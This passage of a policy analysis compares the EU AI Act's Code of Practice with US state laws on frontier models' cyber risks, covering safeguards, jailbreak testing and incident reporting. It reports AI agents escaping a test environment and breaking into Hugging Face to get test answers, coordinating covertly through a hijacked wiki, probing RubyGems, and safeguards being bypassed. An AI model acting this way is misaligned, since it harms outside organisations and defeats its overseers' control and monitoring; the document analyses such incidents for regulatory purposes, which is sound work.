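Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and decided against a general release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, and often wrote working exploits for them. It also completed a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial control system and could not break out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment.

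Anthropic limited the model to cybersecurity work by vetted partners, many of whom maintain important software. It said that the skills useful for defence would also speed up attacks if everyone had them, so defenders should have them first. Automated monitors looked for misuse but did not block anything, so that defenders could use the model freely.

The card's cyber chapter does not assign the model to a tier, and a footnote explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The decision was cautious, but the voluntary policy would have allowed Anthropic to take more risk.

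Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to trusted partners, and Fable 5, which has the same weights but more safeguards, went on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) puts Mythos 5 in the lower of the two cyber tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the model still needs human help to complete large-scale operations. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. On a similar network with basic defences, it got as far as step 21 of 23.

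Anthropic judged that these results justified adding safeguards even though the model was in the lower tier. In Fable 5, a detector that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. If it is blocked, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead on most of Anthropic's services. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

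That conclusion depends on the safeguards continuing to work. Anthropic tested them against "jailbreaks", techniques for getting around safeguards. A public competition drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one, which would have unlocked most or all cyber tasks. However, the participants were attacking Opus 4.8, protected by similar safeguards, and could not automate their attacks through an API. The UK institute took a few hours to get answers to single harmful requests, and about two more days to get the model to carry out some multi-step attacks. It had not reliably obtained complete long attacks when Fable 5 went on sale, but was still testing. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to repair them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak.

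Under the Code, a developer in this position should not be able to call such a model "similarly safe" to its predecessor just because the two score almost the same on cyber tests with the safeguards on. The benchmarks have to draw out what a capable attacker could get from the model, and the stronger model underneath is a known difference that matters as soon as someone defeats the filters.

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The US government had imposed export controls on 12 June after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter stopped the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Access resumed on 1 July.

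OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the Critical cyber level of its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it broadly after strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions. Shortly before the launch, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. When the safeguards flag an action in ChatGPT, it may ask the user to review the action, but a flagged task running through the API stops.

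The two conditions OpenAI set out for the Critical level before the launch are almost identical to those for Tier 3, the highest tier in the May 2026 version of its Frontier Governance Framework. If Astra has reached Tier 3, the Code requires OpenAI to add a higher tier.

Anthropic put its model in its lowest cyber tier and OpenAI put its model in its highest, yet both companies sold their models to the general public with strong restrictions on cyber use. No one could have predicted either company's decision from the tier alone.

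### The developer marks its own test

In all three cases, the company that wrote the criteria also applied them and had a commercial interest in the result. In the extortion example, the developer could turn a fail into a pass by raising its limit from €400 million to €700 million.

The Code involves outside evaluators and the AI Office, which can contest the developer's justification. Outsiders do find problems, as the UK institute and Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. But evaluators have no veto, and a developer can release a model before they have finished, as Anthropic did. Under the Code, the developer would at least have to explain in the Model Report whether and how the evaluators' findings affected its decision.

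Licensed evaluators would be a stronger check, and Anthropic mentions them in a policy proposal for the United States as something federal law might cover. In the meantime, the AI Office can compare the date a developer set its limit with the date of its test results. A developer that raised its limit after the results came in would need a very good explanation.

### The shifting baseline

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The table compares Mythos 5 with two earlier models.

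| Test, with safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a working exploit for Firefox | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| Open-source targets where the model could at least write to memory through a flaw | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |

On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 did ten times as well as Opus 4.8 but only a quarter better than Mythos Preview. A company that called this a modest improvement by comparing Mythos 5 only with Mythos Preview would be misleading, because ordinary criminals had no access to Mythos Preview.

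Baselines can also change quickly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the successor to GPT-6 Astra came out on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after Astra.

The same thing can happen across companies. Suppose that every developer accepts a model if it adds no more than 30 per cent to the damage possible with the best models already on sale. Six companies in turn release models that each add 25 per cent, starting from yearly damage of €200 million:

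€200 million × 1.25⁶ ≈ €760 million

Every company has followed its own rule honestly, and the damage has almost quadrupled without anyone having decided that this was acceptable.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks is designed so that its baseline moves as existing tools change. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond those tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easily others could find it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a level 4 example, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools is at level 0, whatever its other scores.

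One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak is at level 0. Anthropic acknowledges that the model does the same thing in both cases and that the level changes "because the baseline moved".

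This makes sense for jailbreaks, because a security team has to decide what to fix first and an attacker gains nothing from a flaw that any scanner can find. Anthropic reasoned similarly about the Amazon bypass after its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Blocking what other models already do would also mainly hurt defenders.

The reasoning is riskier when a provider uses it to decide what a model may do. Fable 5's filters are meant to stop it finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, so the range of permitted requests grows as those models improve. Anthropic reports that a later version, Fable 5.1, is at least as good at cyber tasks as Mythos 5, but that its safeguards allow some searches for vulnerabilities that Fable 5 would have blocked. That may well be right for defenders, but it makes the public's access to a model's abilities depend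 partly on what competitors release.

A fixed baseline counts the whole increase in damage against the last company to release a model, which is hard to justify. If the sixth company in the example withheld its model, the damage from the first five would remain, and its customers might go to a competitor. So a signatory still needs to report both comparisons. With a fixed limit of twice the original damage, the fourth release would be the first to exceed it (1.25⁴ ≈ 2.4). The AI Office would then have reason to ask all the developers for stronger safeguards, instead of treating each model as a small step.

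The Code already requires a comparison between the model with its safeguards and the same model at full capability, and competitors' releases cannot affect that comparison. For Fable 5, the gap would be large.

### When everything depends on safeguards

A capability tier also constrains a developer very little if good enough filters can make any tier acceptable, a problem raised by Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Many safeguards can fail together. A universal jailbreak would give an attacker most of what Mythos 5 can do for the price of a Fable 5 subscription, and theft of the weights would also bypass the filters. Anthropic concedes that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

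The alternative, withholding every highly capable model from the public, would also deprive hospitals and small software firms of a tool for finding their own security flaws. Anthropic's approach in April was a compromise, but only selected organisations benefited. Developers can also repair filters, as Anthropic did in June, which they cannot do with published weights. The Code lets a signatory rely on safeguards as long as it tests them accordingly and allows for their failure in its safety margin.

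The Code does not require a signatory to name a risk tier at which it would refuse general release no matter how good the safeguards seemed. The developer of the flaw-finding model could add such a rule to its Framework. The rule could bar general sale of a top-tier model unless the added damage would stay below the developer's limit even if every filter failed for as long as the developer's slowest past repair took.

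## Reporting incidents and answering the AI Office

Three weeks after the developer releases the flaw-finding model behind strong filters, a gang gets past the filters and uses the model to shut down a car-parts factory. Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it sets no deadline in days and no damage threshold. The Code sets deadlines in days, but the developer still has to judge whether the incident is serious.

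### The deadlines

Under Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's Code, the deadline for a first report depends on the type of harm. Three of the four types also appear in the Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due within | In the Act's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
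| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days | No |
| A person's death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

The Code sets numerical deadlines for reporting but no numerical threshold for most of the harms. A single death is enough for the third row to apply, but the Code attaches no number of victims, euros or hours to "serious" or "irreversible".

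Read literally, "irreversible" excludes almost every blackout, because engineers nearly always restore the power. If attackers cut off a region's power for three days, the developer could argue that it has five days, not two, to report the breach behind the blackout. Meeting the shorter deadline would be wiser, because reporting early has little downside. Under the Code's recitals, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm network act legal, compares this principle to the EU's rules on data breaches, where a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

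The reporting period starts when the developer learns of its model's part in the incident, or has good reason to suspect it. If the factory stops on 1 March and the developer's staff find the gang's requests in their account logs on 4 March, the first report is due by 9 March. If nobody had looked at the logs, the period might never have started. Measure 9.1 partly guards against this by requiring signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell customers and other outsiders where they can report problems.

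The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response and any advice for the authorities. The root cause analysis can follow. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, so the next one is due by 6 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due 60 days later, by 19 June. The incident is resolved only once the developer has repaired the harm where possible, and assessed and mitigated the related systemic risks, so blocking the gang's accounts would not be enough.

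The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal noted that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The complaint is minor, but the AI Office does need to know a report's stage because the deadlines are staged.

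### When a break-in counts

The second row of the table is the most important for cyber offence and the only one missing from the Act's definition. The omission could matter because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading of the same term. A signatory could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only to break-ins that also cause one of the Act's harms, such as serious harm to property. Under that reading, it would not have to report an incident in which criminals used the flaw-finding model to copy a company's designs without damaging anything.

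This argument probably fails, because it would exclude most thefts of model weights, which the Code names expressly, and because the Code's recitals favour readings that help to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The better view is that a signatory has promised to report serious breaches as such. Meta and other developers that have not signed the Code have made no such promise. To require a report from them, the AI Office would have to show that the break-in falls within the Act's own list, for example as harm to property or, if the attackers took personal data, as an infringement of fundamental rights.

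An incident does not have to be a "large-scale sophisticated" attack to be reportable. Serious damage to one company may be enough, so the AI Office can hear about attacks much smaller than those the cyber offence clause describes. It will hear less about attacks that fail, because developers have to provide data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident. The Code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If the gang had beaten the developer's filters but the factory's security team had kept the gang out, the developer would have had no duty to report, even though its filters had failed just as badly.

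### The incidents of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, OpenAI was testing the models' offensive cyber skills in an isolated environment, with the usual cyber filters switched off. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without any person telling them to.

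OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public. The Code's five-day deadline applied if the breach was serious. If OpenAI first learned of its models' involvement from Hugging Face's announcement, its report was due on 21 July, the day of its own announcement, or sooner if it already knew. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complaining that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". That could be true even if the AI Office had a report, because the Office must keep such reports confidential.

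The incident fits the Code's list of risks a little awkwardly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI called it a warning shot on two of the four specified risks, loss of control and cyber offence. Cyber offence is the less obvious fit, because much of that clause is about what malicious people could do with a model, and nobody here was malicious. The reporting rule avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the model's involvement led to a breach.

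The same summer, an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. This too happened during tests. Whether the three break-ins amount to a serious breach should depend on what the model reached and what it did there. The Code allows a signatory to put several similar incidents into one report, as long as it meets the deadline for the first.

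*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be, so the duty to report depends partly on luck. The facts of the case make this plausible. One of the two models was OpenAI's flagship, so OpenAI could not treat the whole incident as research on an unreleased model. OpenAI had also signed the Code, which covers cybersecurity breaches separately. The victim, a technology company, noticed the attack and announced it. If an unreleased model from a non-signatory had done the same to a firm that never noticed, the legal case for a report would have been much weaker, and the AI Office might not have known to ask about it.

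### Models still in testing

The weakest point is the exemption in Article 2 for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released. On a broad reading of the exemption, that model, the more dangerous of the two, was outside the Act.

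The exemption does not cover real-world testing, so whether it applies may depend on whether an accidental escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating outside its controlled environment. The Commission instead told MLex that internal use of a model, including tests like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the EU would have to update the Act if the broad reading of the exemption is right, because the risk begins when the technology exists, before a company starts selling it.

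The Commission's argument seems weak for a pure test. In its FAQ, it counts internal use if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the Union, and an ordinary test does neither. The argument based on real-world testing is more convincing, since the exemption makes sense only while nobody outside the laboratory is exposed. A court might still object that "testing" implies a plan and that nobody planned the exposure.

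Signatories have less room to argue that incidents before release are exempt, because their commitment to report covers "the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code's recitals includes development before release. A voluntary code cannot widen the scope of the Act, but a company that relies on the Code to show compliance would have little credibility if it claimed that this period did not count.

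Arnold and Llerena give practical reasons for extending reporting duties to unreleased models. They wrote mainly about US state laws, but their reasons apply in Europe too. Developers are likely to be the first users of their own best models, and they often run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. A reporting duty that begins at release would miss the period when a company is using its most capable model with the weakest safeguards.

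### Incidents that outsiders found

Two older incidents became public in September 2026, and both are harder to classify than the attack on Hugging Face. In the first, OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. In the second, independent researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

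A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems. Accounts conflict on whether it reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The date of any report matters because the agents took over the wiki in the spring, and OpenAI did not confirm this publicly until 5 September, when its leadership had known for weeks.

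Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. If so, OpenAI is not clearly wrong, since the agents stole nothing from the wiki and caused no measurable harm. The Next Web also pointed out that such an incident has no obvious reporting deadline under the Code. Still, taking over someone else's website is at least arguably a cybersecurity breach. A regulator would also want to know about a channel through which agents coordinate for two months without their developer noticing, whatever the damage. A damage threshold would not have helped, since any plausible one would have excluded both incidents.

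OpenAI has since published an internal framework for reporting such cases faster and has disclosed several more. But a duty to report cannot work if the developer does not notice the incident. Outside researchers found the wiki, which OpenAI's monitoring had missed.

### What the AI Office can do without a harm figure

The Commission can begin with a request for information. If the developer does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also evaluate the model or ask the developer to take specific measures.

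Lawyers disagree about how far those measures go. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer and member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its ultimate power is to fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists recalls among the Commission's enforcement actions. These views are partly compatible, because Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission depends on the developer to carry out the recall, and a developer that refuses risks a fine.

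The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company that turns over €20 billion a year could have to pay up to

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The Commission can also impose fines for refusing corrective measures or supplying incomplete information. This largely explains how a regulator can enforce a duty that has no numerical harm threshold. The AI Office can show that a report on the factory arrived on 20 March instead of 9 March, or that a company left out half of the requested test results, without deciding how much harm is too much.

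The AI Office can also use the developer's own figures. In the earlier example, the flaw-finding model was acceptable only if the developer could close any hole in its filters within 11 days. If the incident report shows that the gang had access for 30 days, the developer's argument for release has failed, and the developer must repeat the assessment. This gives an advantage to developers that gave no number, which the Office could reduce by asking for one in its requests for information.

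The AI Office would find it difficult to act against a developer that met every deadline, answered every question and followed its own rules, but whose rules were too lax. It would have to show that the developer's acceptance criteria were inadequate. Because the law sets no harm figure to compare with the developer's limit, the Office would have to argue from the state of the art, other developers' practice and the purpose of the Act. It could win such a case, but probably only after years of litigation.

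### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose AI, remarks in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the "Simple request for information" was not as simple as its title suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

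Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. More than 30 companies received requests, but many of these were about copyright, and the safety questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models.

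Virkkunen later said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). She also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This would be too simple as a legal test, because developers would learn to stop admitting that their systems are dangerous.

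In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report. The requests partly concerned whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

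By 24 November the Commission had asked both companies more questions. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. As of early December 2026, every publicly known step was a request for information. The Commission had announced no fine, recall or finding of a breach.

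Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers, and the AI Office is also short of staff. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to The Next Web. A year earlier, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had called for the AI Safety unit to grow to 100. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. The Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Office therefore has to rely heavily on what developers choose to tell it.

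The AI Office has at least set up other ways to receive information. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on the models. After the wiki and RubyGems cases, these may be more useful than the formal reports.

### How the vague words could get a fixed meaning

The Code's recitals require signatories to interpret it in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act, so its interpretation depends heavily on what the Office publishes. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, gives an idea of how the Code may be interpreted, using Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the rule. It also draws on general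 principles of EU law, including proportionality, and on practice in other safety-critical industries. From this analysis it develops recommendations and a checklist.

The same method would help interpret "serious cybersecurity breach". In ordinary language, a breach can be serious because of what the intruder reached, even if the damage is small. The surrounding text supports this reading, because the Code lists harm to property separately and names the theft of weights, which may damage nothing at first. The rule's purpose, early warning, also supports it. A break-in at a platform that thousands of companies depend on would then be serious even if its owner repaired everything within a day. Proportionality would exclude an agent that logs in to an abandoned test account and leaves. No such report exists yet for Commitment 9, and one would be more useful than the report on Commitment 8.

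The Commission has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but Freshfields, a law firm, points out that the draft applies only to high-risk AI systems under Article 73 and not to the duty in Article 55. Its explanations of terms the two articles share will probably still influence how people read Article 55, which would carry over the draft's faults too. An article in Tech Policy Press criticises the draft for assuming that one system causes one failure at one time. This objection already applies to real incidents, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on two models and those on the wiki were exchanging messages with one another.

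Companies that have signed the Code discuss how to apply it with the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce. These discussions could produce a shared interpretation faster than formal guidance would, and engineers who know how incidents unfold could improve it. But the companies might agree on the interpretation that requires the least of them. The AI Office could limit this risk by publishing any interpretation it accepts, so that outsiders can object.

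Rules for evaluators could settle other terms. The Code already defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, and it requires test results to be informative about the model's behaviour outside the test. If the AI Office begins to run its own cyber evaluations, developers will quickly start preparing for the conditions it chooses, such as the number of attempts and the tools available to the model. The harmonised standards that should eventually replace the Code could formalise these conditions. They are more likely to fix how developers measure cyber capabilities than how much harm is acceptable, because engineers on a standards committee can agree on a test procedure but have no special authority to decide what society should tolerate.

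### Comparing one developer with another

Even a well-staffed AI Office would have trouble comparing developers, because each chooses its own tests and its own way of reporting the results. A success rate on one company's hacking challenges is hard to compare with another company's results from a simulated network. In the open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, the signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, for instance about computing power and test results.

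The Code expects evaluations to be reproducible, and developers can show this by, for example, giving the AI Office the data, code and a description of the test environment. With those, the Office could run one company's test on another company's model. This would demand little of the developers, but the Office would need access to the models and staff with time to do the work, and it has been short of both.

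Another article in Tech Policy Press argues that evaluations, documentation and incident reports should form a single pipeline instead of three separate compliance tasks. This makes good sense for cyber offence. If a developer's tests suggested that its filters would hold for several days and a gang bypassed them in an hour, the incident report should lead to a change in the tests.

Incident numbers need the same care. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, but a bare count can mislead. In an invented example, company A reports 12 escapes from test environments in 40 million hours of agent activity, and company B reports 3 in 2 million hours. A looks four times worse. Per million hours, however, the figures are

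A: 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3

B: 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5

so B's rate is five times as high. If A's monitoring catches 90 per cent of escapes and B's only 30 per cent, the estimated true rates are about 0.33 and 5, and B is 15 times worse. A developer should therefore report the hours of activity and an estimate of how much its monitoring misses. It could produce that estimate by staging escapes and counting how many its monitors catch.

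Without such figures, the companies that look hardest for incidents will appear to be the most dangerous. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. They also suggest that regular reports could replace urgent ones for all but the most severe events. Regular reports would suit near misses, which have no deadline at present and rarely need an immediate response. Full anonymity goes too far for the EU, because the AI Office needs to know which company to question. The Office could instead receive the reports under the companies' names and publish only the combined figures.

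## Testing the EU wording against the US states' figures

California, New York and Illinois also require developers of the most capable models to plan for cyber-attacks, but their laws set casualty and dollar thresholds, which the EU's Code does not. All three define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. If the developer sells the flaw-finding model in both Europe and the United States, it has to follow both kinds of rule, and can compare what each requires for the same attack.

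### The figures in the three laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) applies the figures to only three kinds of conduct by a model: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; and evading the control of its developer or user. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York.

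The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". The amendment introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) repealed that text and adopted California's definition. California had also changed its figure, since an earlier version of SB 53 used more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

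Both states halved the casualty threshold and kept the $1 billion damage threshold, which looks more like the result of negotiation than a calculation of where catastrophe begins. SB 53 requires a state department to review some of the law's definitions every year, including the computing threshold, but not the harm figures.

| Law | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | First report due within | Maximum penalty per violation | In force |
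|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1bn | 15 days | $1m | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act of 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1bn | 72 hours | $10m, then $30m | Replaced |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1bn | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1bn | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m | January 2027 |

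All three current laws require a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does not require developers to write a framework until 2028, when yearly independent audits also begin.

### What the figures trigger

The states' figures determine which risks a developer's published framework must address. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Its framework must describe how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and considers the results when deciding whether to release a model.

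The figures also help to define the "critical safety incidents" that a developer must report. One type is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Loss of control over a model, theft of its weights and unauthorised access to them also count if they cause even one death or injury.

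Developers still need their own risk tiers alongside the states' figures. Under SB 53, a developer's framework must cover the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) prints this clause next to the Code's Measure 4.1. The developer chooses the capability levels under both, but only the Code requires them to be measurable. In California, the developer of the flaw-finding model starts from the $1 billion figure and must still work out how good at hacking a model would have to be to cause an incident of that size.

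The laws also leave open how likely the incident has to be. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a single $1.2 billion attack. The expected damage is

0.01 × $1.2 billion = $12 million a year

If a 1 per cent chance is enough for a "material" risk, the framework has to address it. The invented extortion scenario has expected damage of €2.4 billion a year, about 200 times as much (treating a euro as a dollar), yet the framework can leave it out because no single attack causes close to $1 billion in damage.

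### Five cases under both systems

This comparison is for a developer that has signed the Code, counts as a large frontier developer and is subject to all three state laws in their current form. In the table, "Limited" means the developer may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. "Own framework" means the only limits are those the developer has set itself.

| Case | Code: assess beforehand? | Code: release? | Code: report? | States: assess beforehand? | States: release? | States: report? |
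|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 extortion attacks in a year, run by criminal groups, at €50m each | Yes | Limited | Yes, within 5 days for each serious breach | No | No limit | No |
| One autonomous attack, $1.2bn in damage | Yes | Limited | Yes, within 5 days | Yes | Own framework | Yes, within 15 days or 72 hours |
| Two-day regional power outage, no deaths | Yes | Limited | Yes, within 2 or 5 days | Yes, because a worse outage could reach the figures | Own framework | Probably not |
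| Human-directed attack on hospitals, 60 deaths | Yes | Limited | Yes, within 5 days | Probably not | No limit | Probably not |
| Hugging Face incident | Yes, though the Act's exemption for testing causes doubt | Limited, including development and internal use | Yes, within 5 days if the breach was serious | Yes, if a worse escape could reach the figures | Own framework | Probably not |

The extortion attacks fall outside the state definition because they are separate incidents. A prosecutor could argue that one agent's overnight attacks on 48 firms are a "single incident", which the state laws do not define, but that argument would be weak for attacks by 120 independent groups over a year. Under the Code, the developer must address the whole pattern of attacks before release. A factory shutdown costing €50 million is also clearly a serious breach under the Code.

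Both systems cover the autonomous $1.2 billion attack because the model carried it out itself, which is clearly a material contribution. The states do not count falls in share prices, however, so if $300 million of the total were lost share value, the remaining $900 million would be below their threshold. Otherwise the threshold makes little difference in this case, because a developer could not credibly tell the AI Office that a $1.2 billion attack was not serious.

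For the power outage, suppose the model acted alone and most of the cost was lost production, with some spoiled food and damaged equipment. The state laws count intangible property, so lawyers could argue over whether lost production counts, but the total would probably stay below $1 billion. The developer would then have nothing to report under those laws. The 24-hour rule would not change this, even if patients who depend on electrical equipment were in danger, because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. Under the Code, the developer would have to report the outage, and the vague word "irreversible" would affect only whether it had two days or five to do so.

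The attack on the hospitals exceeds the figure of 50, but it does not count if people directed it, because the laws cover a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The laws do not define "meaningful", so in a case like the 2025 espionage campaign, where AI did most of the tactical work, a company and a prosecutor could disagree about whether the remaining human role was meaningful. If the attackers had used stolen weights, the developer would have to report the theft after the first death, whoever was directing the model.

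This condition matters a great deal for the flaw-finding model because the developer mainly worries about criminals using it as a tool. The state definition covers a model's help to people for biological and chemical weapons but mostly not for cyber-attacks, whereas the Code's clause on cyber offence expressly includes lower barriers for malicious actors.

Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in is very unlikely to have caused $1 billion in damage, so any duty to report it would have to come from the rule on deception. The test measured hacking skill, so the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception may not apply. But breaking out of a test environment is not in itself deception, and OpenAI would also have had to see a material increase in catastrophic risk.

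The state laws are clearer than the EU's about what the developer should have done before the incident. Frameworks must cover risks from the internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. They cannot argue, as they can in Europe, that the law exempts a model because it is still in testing.

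### Scope

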